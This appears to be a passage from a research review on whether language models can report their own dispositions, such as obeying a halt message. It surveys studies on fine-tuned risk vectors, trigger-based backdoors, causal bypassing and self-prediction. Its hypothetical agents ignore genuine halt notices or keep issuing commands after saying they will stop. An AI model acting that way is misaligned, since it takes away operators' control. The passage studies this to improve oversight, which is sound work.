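Training can teach a model to make reports about its activations that it would not otherwise make, though not for every quantity. But outperforming the lookup table does not prove that the model reads the routing decision itself. The table does not account for the rest of the sentence, which also influences the routing, so the model could have learned to infer the likely expert from context.

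Geiping could test this because small rounding differences sometimes change which expert the router ranks first for identical text. In those cases the trained model usually named one of the two nearly tied experts, but it identified the top-ranked one only at about chance level. It did better when he deliberately altered the routing, scoring above chance except when he substituted a random expert. The model's reports therefore reflect some changes inside the network but not very small ones.

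### What an equivalent test for dispositions would require

One of Lindsey's examples used a vector for "shutdown". Opus 4.1 detected it and claimed an emotional response, which the experiment could not verify. If the agent asked about halting did equally well, it would correctly report that a thought about shutdown was active, but it would still not have reported whether it stops when an operator tells it to.

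Networks A and B from the earlier example could both pass. They differ only in how a silent unit affects their response to a real halt message, so that one would stop and the other would carry on. As long as the injection does not activate that unit, they will detect the vector equally often and describe it in the same words. They would also give the same correct answers to Geiping's questions about the token "operator". In each of these experiments, the model has to report something already present in its activations and does not have to find a disposition. With an injection, the experimenter has put that content there, at a strength chosen because it works.

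An equivalent test would have to change the weights instead. Experimenters would fine-tune some copies of an agent to stop at a halt message and others to carry on, and stage real interruptions to confirm the difference. They would then ask every copy about halting, with no halt message in the input and no steering vector. The fine-tuning examples would have to show the behavior without describing it, since a copy trained on "I always stop when told" could repeat that sentence.

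Both groups would also need similar amounts of fine-tuning on similar text. Otherwise a copy might detect only that someone had altered it, much as Qwen detected an injection and guessed "apple". To pass, the copy would have to say which way it would act. A counterpart to the gaslight condition would leave the weights unchanged and use the prompt to instruct the agent to ignore halt messages. This would test whether the agent can tell an instruction from its own tendency.

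By the two-network argument, average accuracy above 50 percent across two equal groups would mean that the fine-tuning had affected the activations produced by the question itself. This is possible because some fine-tuning acts much like a permanent injection.

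## Tendencies that show in the activations before they are exercised

A weight that acts only on a halt message does not affect the activations when the agent reads a question about halting. But training could instead change a layer so that it adds nearly the same vector v to the residual stream on every input, much as a bias does. If v makes the agent more inclined to stop, it is also present when the agent reads a recipe or is asked whether it would stop. A copy trained to carry on would have a different vector in the same place. The two-network argument does not apply to these copies, because they compute different activations on the question.

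### Risk-taking as a constant vector

This mechanism may explain a finding by Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned models on choices between a risky and a safe option, always rewarding the same kind, without any text labeling the options as risky or safe. When later asked about themselves, the models trained on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated this with Gemma 3 12B and looked for what the training had changed. A LoRA adapter on a single layer worked as well as adapters on every layer, with the best results at layer 22. The adapter had rank 64, so it could have added vectors in up to 64 independent directions, mixed differently for each token.

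To see what the adapter added, they compared the layer's output with and without it on 20 tokens from a training example about a gamble and 20 tokens from a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. The differences gave 40 vectors, or 780 pairs. They measured each pair's cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Its absolute value was almost always close to 1, so the adapter was adding vectors along nearly the same line in both texts.

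That measurement ignores the lengths of the vectors and, because it takes the absolute value, whether two of them point in opposite directions. The adapter could therefore have been adding much more on some tokens than on others. To address this, Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they left the weights unchanged and trained a single steering vector, which they added at the last token before the model's answer. The steered model described its attitude to risk as accurately as the model with the adapter, so a fixed vector is enough to produce that accuracy.

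They also applied the logit lens to a vector extracted from the adapter of a model trained on safe choices. The ten highest-scoring tokens included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reduction in several other languages, along with "clarinet". The method was less helpful in another task, where a model learned from distances and directions that a code-named city was Tokyo. The tokens for that model's vector made no apparent sense.

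Wang and colleagues offer what they call a fuzzy hypothesis that the original model already represents concepts such as caution and that many of its circuits use them. Training would then produce safe choices most easily by pushing the activations toward that existing representation, and the circuits that answer questions about the model would use it too. This would explain why the models can describe a pattern that nobody described to them. When the experimenters trained vectors for a mathematical function several times from different random starting points, the resulting vectors had little in common, so a disposition need not have one fixed place in the activations.

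### The smallest change that works

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tried the smallest possible adapter, with rank 1 and in a single layer. Leaving out a scaling factor, such an adapter adds

B(Ax)

to the layer's output. A is a single row that turns the activations x into one number, and B is the vector that this number multiplies. The adapter can add more or less of B, but it can't add anything else.

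The experimenters used three behaviors from Betley and colleagues. One model took financial risks and another wrote insecure code. The third played a game in which it had to get the user to say a particular word, "ring" or "spring", without saying the word itself. They then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and recorded the share of answers that described the trained behavior. They also tried two steering vectors in place of the adapter. One was the main direction of the adapter's output, and they trained the other directly.

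| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Main direction of the adapter's output | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The rank-1 figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer for each behavior. Chance accuracy also differs between questions. It is 50% on "secure or insecure" but 10% on a question that asks which of ten words the model wants to hear. Even so, one direction in one layer accounts for most of what a much larger adapter achieves, and for nearly all of it in the first two behaviors.

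The directions for different behaviors were nearly unrelated. Bozoukov and colleagues trained copies of one Qwen model on risky choices and on insecure code, and compared three vectors for each. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. The larger of these are more than one would expect from random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the shared component seems to matter little for self-description. When the experimenters removed it from the risk vectors, the rate of correct self-description stayed at 0.92 or above. When they swapped the vectors, risk vectors produced descriptions of insecure coding at rates of only 0.18 to 0.22, and code vectors produced descriptions of risk-taking at only 0.10 or 0.11.

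Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness of this kind is specific to each domain. The vectors are specific, but the model could still have a general mechanism for describing itself. Such a mechanism would be in the original weights, and therefore the same in both copies, while each vector supplied only the content, risk in one case and insecurity in the other. We would expect unrelated vectors with or without a general mechanism.

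### A behavior that waits for its trigger

The results are worse for behavior that depends on a trigger. Wang and colleagues trained models to choose the risky option when a trigger appeared in the prompt and the safe option otherwise. The models behaved as trained on almost all new examples of the same kind. But when asked questions meant to reveal whether they had such a trigger, they did worse than the original model. Betley and colleagues had reported more success with a similar test, so the failure may depend on the model or the training.

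A steering vector could also produce this behavior, which is surprising because the experimenters added the same vector with and without the trigger. Attention probably explains this. At each token, an attention head computes a query, which determines which earlier tokens the head draws on. Adding the vector changes the query at the last token, perhaps so that it matches the trigger if there is one, and information from the trigger then pushes the model toward risk. When Wang and colleagues restored the original queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

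If the explanation is right, the vector was present in the activations when the experimenters asked about the trigger. The steered model therefore processed the question differently from the original model, and an accurate report was possible in principle. But the vector may not have represented anything like "I take risks when I see this phrase". It may only have changed what attention would pick up, and the question contained nothing for it to pick up. A trace in the activations is thus necessary for such a report but not sufficient. The experiment can't show that steering vectors make these reports especially hard, since the models with adapters also failed.

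An agent's readiness to stop could resemble either case. Training might have given it a general deference to operators. That deference would affect its activations whenever operators come up, and the agent could describe it much as the other models described their caution. Or the agent might have learned to respond to a particular form of halt message, such as a line that begins with a certain keyword, which would be more like the backdoor. Both kinds of agent could stop in every ordinary test, but varying the wording of the halt message would help tell them apart.

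### Whether the vector causes the report directly

The logit lens showed that a vector that pushes activations toward caution also makes words about caution more likely. This may be the only reason a model calls itself cautious.

Suppose a model is equally likely to choose a gamble or a sure payment, and equally likely to answer "risky" or "safe" when asked to describe itself. In this example, with invented numbers, training adds a vector that raises the score of the gamble by 3 and the score of "risky" by 2. The model now gambles 95 percent of the time and calls itself risky 88 percent of the time. With the opposite vector, these figures are 5 and 12 percent. Because the same vector shifts both choices and reports, the reports track the behavior closely across the two models without either model detecting anything about itself.

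Morris and Plunkett (2025) named the general problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. It occurs when an experimenter's change inside a model leads to a correct report by a path that does not pass through the state the report is about. Betley and colleagues had already raised this possibility. They said their models might be introspecting while they answered, or the behavior and the report might be "two different effects of the same training data".

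Morris and Plunkett consider the detection of injected concepts the best available evidence against bypassing, because a vector for capital letters, for example, has no obvious connection with the idea of having received an injection. They give much less weight to a model's naming of the concept, since the vector could produce the name directly. When a model with a risk vector outputs "risky", the vector could likewise produce the word directly, so the constant-vector experiments provide the weaker kind of evidence.

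Wang and colleagues steered a model with a single vector and changed nothing else, so that vector must have produced both the model's choices and its self-description. This does rule out one kind of bypass, in which the self-description comes from a separate sentence, such as "I am cautious," that training stored and that would survive the vector's removal. If the vector is the basis of the disposition, the self-description depends on that basis. Partly for this reason, Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, takes the result to suggest that a model's awareness of its tendencies comes at least in part from an introspective mechanism.

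This doesn't quite meet his own definition, which excludes a direct translation of the vector into the word "risky". Neither Wang and colleagues nor Bozoukov and colleagues tested whether the model does more than translate. They have good evidence that the report depends on the vector, but none that the model detects the vector.

Still, the vector must do more than make one word likelier. Bozoukov and colleagues asked the model to rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100, and a higher score for the token "risky" would not raise that number. They also asked for a dictionary definition of the word the model wants the user to say. A vector that acts on the concept of risk, or of a ring, could influence all these answers. It is unclear whether the vector ties the concept to the model in particular or brings it into whatever the model talks about.

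Asking the model about others would be a useful control. If a model with a risk vector also says that the average investor, its user and a rival model are risk-seeking, its description of itself is weak evidence of introspection. The sample questions that Bozoukov and colleagues list are all about the model and its aims. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) used a similar control for concept injection in small models. It measured how far injections raised the score of "yes", both for the question about injected thoughts and for questions like "Is the Moon made of green cheese?" The two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999, and subtracting one from the other left an average effect near zero. The paper adds that larger models may not have this problem.

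A report that depends on the vector is right only while the vector still determines the behavior, which matters even to a developer who doesn't care whether the model notices anything. If later training made a model avoid gambles by changing other weights and left the risk vector in place, the model would choose safely but still call itself risky. Training a model on correct reports doesn't necessarily prevent this, since *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that such training can itself lead to causal bypassing.

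### Knowing whether one knows

A model's tendency to give LeBron James's date of birth correctly or incorrectly is also a disposition. But as with the capital of France, any question about this tendency includes the name, which the relevant weights can act on before the model answers.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals that mark a name as familiar or unfamiliar. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Then they examined the activations at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Across all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only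 on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men* activated the features for known names, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated those for unknown names. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers.

These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature for unknown names in the smaller model, it refused to answer almost every question. Strengthening the feature for known names made it invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The feature for unknown names also weakened the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name, so it partly controls the recall it appears to predict.

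Lindsey doubts that this is introspection. In earlier work, he and others found that the mechanism for recognizing a name seems to run separately from the one that retrieves information about it. A model could therefore judge whether it knows something by using a circuit that estimates what it probably knows, without consulting that knowledge. If so, changing what the model knows should not update its judgment.

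In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught new facts to seven models and compared how well each model could judge, before and after the training, whether it would answer a question correctly. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question it gets right than to one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is chance. All seven models answered more questions correctly after the training, but six became worse at judging which ones. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy rose from 39 to 51 percent while its AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519. Some models began to doubt answers they could now give, and some of the larger ones became overconfident.

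This is close to the situation the two-network argument describes, but in ordinary trained models. The disposition changed with the weights, but the self-assessment did not change to match. The link was not permanently lost, since further training on the judgments raised the same model's AUROC to 0.79 and kept nearly all of its new accuracy. Fu and colleagues located the judgment about two-thirds of the way through the network, later than the layers where earlier research had found the facts.

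Such a signal may also partly reflect how hard a question is for any model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations on the question or those of a different model. The two worked about equally well. Models in the study were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions, so a probe on one model could predict another's correctness by tracking difficulty. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 percent, but they gave none in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the factual advantage comes from each model's own memory retrieval, which would also explain why it grows in later layers.

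A probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested whether models act on it. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose track record it has seen. The goal is to maximize the team's number of correct answers. The model never has to describe its confidence, so it can't score well by giving a fluent but empty self-report. Ackerman measured how well the model's decisions matched its performance on the same questions in an earlier test, controlling for surface clues to difficulty such as topic and length.

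Many of the models delegated more on questions they had got wrong, and newer ones did so more consistently. But the partial correlation between delegating and answering wrongly never exceeded 0.3, which corresponds to about 9 percent of the variation left after the controls. It reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman measured uncertainty by the spread of the model's answer probabilities instead of by whether its answers were right. The models often relied on the surface clues instead. He also could not fully exclude the possibility that later training had simply taught the models which kinds of question they tend to fail, a limitation he lists in a conference presentation of the work (Ackerman 2026).

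Even these modest results come from a favorable case, since a question about halting does not contain the halt message itself.

### From small adapters to full training

Wang et al. and Bozoukov et al. trained their models on very uniform examples. When every correct choice in a training set is the risky one, adding a constant vector that pushes the model toward risk lowers the error on every example. Developers train assistants and agents on a vast mixture of tasks, where a constant vector that helped with one task would often hurt performance on others.

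In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues took 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing a false fact or giving bad medical advice, and ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text. They averaged the difference between the two sets of activations over the first few tokens. Adding this average difference to a model's activations made it write text that resembled the fine-tuning data. Another language model, given this material and five chances to question the fine-tuned model, identified the general purpose of the training in 91 percent of cases. With fifty chances and no such material, it did so in 39 percent.

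Narrow training therefore leaves a constant trace across a much wider range of behaviors than risk-taking. But Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the kind of broad training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Mixing ordinary web text into the narrow training data also removed most of the trace. One part web text to ten parts fine-tuning data clearly reduced it, although in one model the false beliefs also became weaker. Minder and colleagues regard the traces as a form of overfitting and warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models that acquired their behaviors naturally.

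The effect of adapter size is less predictable. A larger adapter gives training more freedom, which can lead to a tendency that the model is less able to describe. Wang and colleagues trained models on inputs and outputs of a mathematical function with a meaningless name, then asked them what the function did. Models with an adapter in one early layer could often answer, but models with adapters in every layer almost never could, probably because the larger adapters fitted the training examples in some less general way. Bozoukov and colleagues found no comparable drop with their larger adapter, which did slightly worse on insecure code but better on the word game.

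Constant vectors also probably don't fully explain accurate self-reports. Plunkett and colleagues' fine-tuned models reported different preferences for each of 100 invented characters, whereas a constant vector pushing toward one general concept would have given every character much the same preferences.

Minder and colleagues could subtract the original model's activations, but a deployed model can't. It has only the sum h + v, with no separate copy of the original activation h to compare it with. It can respond to the added vector v if v resembles something its later layers already use, as a push toward caution does. A vector with no such meaning could alter the model's behavior and still leave it unable to report anything about the vector.

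An agent's readiness to stop would normally come from broad training, so it is less likely to leave a strong, constant trace in the activations. It could still leave a weaker trace that appears only when the text is about operators and interruptions, which an average over random web pages would miss. So far, the evidence for such traces comes from models trained to have one conspicuous habit.

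## Predicting one's own behavior by simulating the situation

In self-simulation, a model works out what it would do in a situation by responding to a description of it, then reports the result. For example, a question about stopping describes a situation in which the model might stop. The model can use its weights to process that description, even if its readiness to stop leaves no trace while it reads unrelated text. This method works if the model responds to the description much as it would to the situation itself.

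In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) speculated that self-simulation explains why models could learn to predict their own responses. Their experiments measured how accurate the predictions were but did not look inside the network to see how it made them.

### Two steps in one forward pass

In one example, a model has to say what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". The early and middle layers compute the word the model would have written, "Fuji". Later layers then find its second character, and the model outputs "u" without writing "Fuji".

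The second step is harder than it looks. Models process tokens rather than letters, so the later layers have to recall how "Fuji" is spelled, like any other fact, and there must be enough layers left to do this. A model completing the sentence can use every layer to compute the word, but a model simulating the completion must compute it earlier. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so if "Fuji" became available only at layer 75, five layers would remain for the spelling.

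Longer responses make the shortage much worse. To write a reply of 50 tokens, an 80-layer model runs 50 passes in sequence, so the last token can depend on a chain of up to 4,000 layers. If the model has to describe the same reply without writing any of it, the chain is only 80 layers long. A longer prompt adds computation in parallel but does not lengthen the chain. A model can predict some properties of a reply without working out most of it. For example, it could predict that it would pan a notoriously bad film without composing the review. But if each part of a reply depends on the parts before it, the model has too few layers to silently simulate more than a short stretch.

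Writing the answer first removes this limit. Once the model has written "Fuji", the next pass receives it at the first layer and has all 80 layers to find the letter. However, writing commits the model to one possibility. Binder and colleagues imagine a model that would name a cat 60 percent of the time, a bear 30 percent and a bat 10 percent. If it writes "bear", it will then report "e" as the second letter, although the second letter of its answer would be "a" 70 percent of the time. A silent simulation could in principle represent all three animals and give "a" a probability of 70 percent.

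Self-simulation would also get around the two-network argument, as long as the description of the situation activates the weights in which the two networks differ. If it doesn't, both networks simulate the same response, and one of them mispredicts its own behavior.

### Training a model to predict itself

Binder and colleagues recorded a model's responses to short prompts and then fine-tuned it on roughly 30,000 questions about those responses. One kind of prompt lists some countries and asks for the next one. A corresponding question quotes the prompt in full and asks what the second character of the model's response would be. Other questions ask whether the response would be an even number, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They avoided asking for the whole response, because a model could get that right by just answering the quoted prompt. They allowed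 no written reasoning and tested the models on kinds of prompts that were not in the training.

They also fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model's only source of information about itself were the training examples, the second model should predict the first model's behavior about as well as the first model does.

| Model whose responses are predicted | Its own accuracy before training | Its own accuracy after training | The other model's accuracy after training |
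|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common response. After training, each model predicted itself better than the other could, so the gap does not come from one model being more capable. More training examples would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

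Self-simulation would explain this pattern. When GPT-4o simulates a response, it gets the response it would give, which helps it predict Llama's response only where the two models agree.

The trained models' predictions also partly reflected how likely alternative responses were, even though their training examples recorded only the most likely response to each prompt. When Llama predicted the second character of an animal name, training reduced the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual ones from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap when predicting Llama was 21.3 points. But GPT-4o predicted Llama better than Llama did on questions about Llama's ethical stance, which are closer to what a developer wants to know. There, GPT-4o's gap was 19.5 points and Llama's was 25.3.

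Binder and colleagues then changed the behavior of the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data included no questions about GPT-4o's own responses. On new prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. For questions about its ethical stance, which have two possible answers, the figures were 76 and 24 percent.

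This is good evidence that the reports depend on the current weights. Causal bypassing could explain the results on the ethical questions alone, because a general push away from wealth-seeking could change both the choices and the answers about them. That explanation works less well for predictions of the second character of a response, which also fit the new behavior better than the old, by 33.8 to 23.7 percent. A general push would not let the model predict which letter comes second in a word it now prefers.

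However, when the experimenters used more than 1,000 examples to change the behavior, the models began to lose the ability to predict themselves. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would lessen this decline. A developer who trained an agent to predict itself and then continued with ordinary training might therefore have to repeat the self-prediction training.

### Longer responses and follow-up questions

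Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to predict a word further into their response.

| Model | First word, before training | First word, after training | Third word, before training | Third word, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 63.2% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.4% | 67.3% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.5% | 45.6% | 3.0% | 3.1% |

The third word of a response usually depends on the first two, so a model that simulates its response has to work out three words in one forward pass. Most models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of a response, or whether a film review would be positive. Binder and colleagues note that self-simulation would explain these failures, since a model probably can't work out a long response in one forward pass. The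 failures don't prove that models simulate themselves, because the third word is also harder to guess by other methods.

In one of their tests, which resembles the question about halting, they trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. But GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5 percent of the time. Llama had learned something true about how it reacts to pressure, but another model could learn it from the same examples. To simulate this reaction, Llama would have had to compute its first answer, then the effect of the follow-up, and whether the second answer differed from the first.

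Similarly, an agent that receives a halt message might write "Understood, stopping now" and then issue one more command to tidy up, followed by several others. A simulation that ended after that reply would predict that the agent stops.

### Whether a near-identical model would do as well

GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data, architecture and style. If a model predicts its own behavior better than a very different model can, the reason could be introspective access, or merely that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and every model is most similar to itself.

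In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They tested 21 open models, including some that differ only in the random seed used for training. For pairs of sentences that differ in grammaticality, they measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. For the other, they asked the model questions like "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", averaging over both orders.

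They then correlated each model's answers with the direct preferences of every model, including its own. Once they controlled for how similar the models were, a model's answers matched its own preferences no better than they matched those of a very similar model. On the sentence pairs that models disagreed about, even the correlation between a model's answers and its own preferences never exceeded 0.25. The models did well on both measures, so they evidently understood the questions.

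A second experiment should have been easier for a model that simulates, because the prompt contained the actual input. It gave the beginning of a text and two candidate words, and asked which was the better continuation. The model only had to work out which word it would have found more likely. Again, the model had no advantage in predicting its own behavior, whether the text was from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense or a random sequence of words.

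These results count against self-simulation in models not trained to do it. If the models had been simulating their own word predictions, their answers should have matched their probabilities much better. That fits Binder and colleagues' finding that models without such training do little better than guessing the most common response. Training may have connected two abilities the models already had, completing the quoted text and answering a question about the result.

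By contrast, self-simulation would predict the lack of an advantage over a near-twin. A twin simulates with almost the same weights, so it should get almost the same response. Song and colleagues point out that Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity between models, and the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama can't show how well a twin would have done. Song and colleagues also accept that a null result doesn't rule out introspection in other settings, such as larger closed models.

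Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, considers the two studies compatible. He thinks models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to their learned abstractions, but that this does not demonstrate explicit awareness of how they process information.

The difficult case for a developer is two nearly identical models that differ in exactly the tendency in question. Suppose further training changes how an agent reacts to a halt message and little else. The old and new versions would resemble each other on almost any general measure, so a predictive advantage based on similarity would not help. The new version's answer would be useful only if producing it used the weights that had changed.

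Later tests of privileged access have also been discouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behavior. One version of each model was trained on claims about itself, and a second version on claims about the other model. Training improved the predictions substantially, but each model predicted the other's behavior just as well as the other predicted its own. The prompts came partly from real conversations, so the task was closer to ordinary use than naming the second letter of a country's name.

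*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models can tell their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their choice of words is. According to a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. This result provides little evidence about self-simulation, because the program applies the temperature to the network's output scores. The setting never enters the network, so the model can infer it only from the words that were produced, as any reader can.

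### Self-prediction without extra training

Naphade and colleagues report more positive results for models that they had not trained to predict their own behavior. One task in their benchmark is the word prediction described earlier, in which a model names the word at a given position, such as the second, in the answer it would give. The ten models they name scored between 38.2 and 60.4 percent.

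Those scores look much better than the third-word results above, but the two experiments are hard to compare. The main text gives the range of K as 1 to 10, the appendix gives it as 1 to 3, and each model has only one score across all values of K. A set with many first words would be far easier than one with many tenth words. When K is 1, the task is also close to the case Binder and colleagues deliberately avoided, in which a model can succeed by starting to answer the question.

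Another task uses ethical dilemmas with two options. Naphade and colleagues had a model reason through each dilemma in writing ten times, and averaged the probabilities it gave to the two options. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would conclude after reasoning. As a control, they asked for its immediate answer. They generated 750 dilemmas by combining different moral conflicts, relationships, settings and complications, and kept only those on which three other models disagreed strongly.

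GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to the conclusions it reached after reasoning than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has latent access to its long-term behavior. This goes beyond predicting a single word, since the reasoning could run to hundreds of tokens.

However, a model can score well on their measure by hedging. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and large when one gives a low probability to an outcome that is likely under the other. As an invented example, suppose a model gives option A 60 percent after reasoning but 95 percent in its immediate answer. The divergence is 0.56. If the model had answered 50 percent without considering the dilemma, the divergence would have been 0.02. Asking a model to predict its future conclusion may just make it less confident. To rule this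 out, an experimenter could compare the predictions with immediate answers moved towards 50 percent by a fixed amount.

Naphade and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in another model, Qwen3-32B. The two kinds of prompt began to produce different choices at layer 60, where the request for a prediction spread attention more widely over the text. Transferring this attention pattern to the immediate-answer run accounted for 23.9 percent of the difference in the scores. This shows that the request changed how the model read the dilemma, but not that the model first computed its eventual choice and then reported it, as self-simulation requires.

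Naphade and colleagues compared models' predictions of themselves with other models' predictions of them and found an advantage for self-prediction (p = 0.021). If models had no real advantage in predicting themselves, a difference at least this large would occur about 2 percent of the time. That would be moderate evidence if the comparison were sound, but the paper does not name the statistical test. Unlike the second models in Binder and colleagues' experiments, the other models had never seen the behavior of the model they were predicting, which could by itself explain why they did worse. Naphade and colleagues also did not control for similarity. The text refers to the average of all the other models, but a caption refers to the average of the best-scoring ones.

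A smaller experiment by the same researchers bears on how self-prediction could arise. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. When asked what its first or second word would be, the model named the assigned words more often than before, although the training had included no questions about itself. Training on behavior can therefore change self-predictions directly, at least when a question brings out the same word whether it is asked directly or quoted in a request for a prediction. The effect was easier to see because the researchers had limited the model's output to the 50 words in use.

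### What a question about halting leaves out

In most of these experiments, the question includes the whole situation. For example, a prompt about the next country in a list contains everything the model would see if it had to name the country. By contrast, the question "Would you stop if an operator told you to halt midway through a task?" has 14 words, while an agent in the middle of a task may be reading tens of thousands.

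This calculation uses invented numbers to show what the missing text could do. The scores work as they did for networks A and B.

| What the agent processes | Change in score | Total score | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the description | – | +3.0 | 95% |
| Also a half-finished task | −1.5 | +1.5 | 82% |
| Also a tight deadline | −1.0 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Also a halt notice that arrives in tool output | −1.5 | −1.0 | 27% |
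| Also a keyword that the agent has learned to obey | +4.0 | +3.0 | 95% |

A model that simulated the description perfectly would predict a 95 percent chance that it would stop. That prediction is badly wrong in the situation on the fourth line, even though the simulation contained no mistake. It is right again on the last line, but only because the omissions happen to cancel out.

An agent that has moved half of a database may recognize that stopping now would leave the system unusable, and may continue until it reaches a safer point. The question mentions a task but not its state. A real record also contains a long series of the agent's own commands, which makes another command more likely because language models tend to continue patterns in their input.

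Pressure to keep working can come from a user who has written three times that the work must be finished by noon, or from instructions not to give up. Asking an agent whether it would stop when told to doesn't recreate that pressure. If anything, the pressure is to say yes, because the person asking probably hopes for that answer.

Tool output creates a different problem. An agent answering the question already knows that an operator has given an order. In a real task, the notice might be one line in a server log, next to warnings about disk space, and the agent has to recognize it as an operator's order. Developers also train agents to distrust instructions in files and web pages, because attackers can put them there. An agent fully willing to obey operators could ignore a genuine halt notice because it looked like an attack. Its answer to the question would be sincere, but its simulation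 would have left out the step of recognizing the order.

The cue may be missing because the person asking doesn't know that the agent stops only for messages that begin with a certain keyword. Even a question that includes the keyword might not work, because the keyword would be quoted in a sentence instead of appearing at the start of an operator's message.

A developer could make the description more complete by pasting in the record of a real task, with the halt notice inserted where it would appear, and asking what the agent would do next. But the developer could then just run the agent on that record. Binder and colleagues say the same of their own tasks, where running the model is easier than asking it for a prediction. Self-simulation would be most useful for situations that nobody can easily stage, but descriptions of those situations are also the most likely to be wrong.

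An agent could also run a copy of itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided if their prompt had left out certain information. The paper let a model call its own API with the information removed, so that it could see the actual decision. To predict how it would respond to being halted, an agent could write a mock record of an interrupted task, send it to a fresh copy and report what the copy did. This gets around the limit on layers because the copy can react over as many steps as it needs. The accuracy of the result still depends on how closely the mock record resembles a real interruption.

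The agent might also answer a question about halting without simulating anything. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models' predictions about their own behavior are mostly generic, and a model could produce such a prediction from what it has learned about AI assistants. Adding details to the question would help show whether the agent is simulating the situation. If a deadline makes the agent less likely to stop in staged tasks, but mentioning the deadline in the question doesn't change its answer, the answer probably doesn't come from a simulation of that situation.

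### Access to a disposition or an exercise of it

If the agent simulates the situation and correctly predicts its own behavior, one could say that it has consulted its disposition, or only that it has exercised the disposition on a description of the situation and reported the result.

The argument for calling this access is that a disposition is a fact about how the model responds to certain inputs, so the obvious way to find out about it is to give the model such an input. People learn about themselves in a similar way. Someone who wonders whether they would speak up against a rude boss may imagine the scene and notice what they feel like saying, and we would normally count the result as self-knowledge. In Binder and colleagues' altered model, such a report also changed when the behavior changed, without anyone teaching the model the new answer. A stored sentence about the old behavior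 would not have changed in that way.

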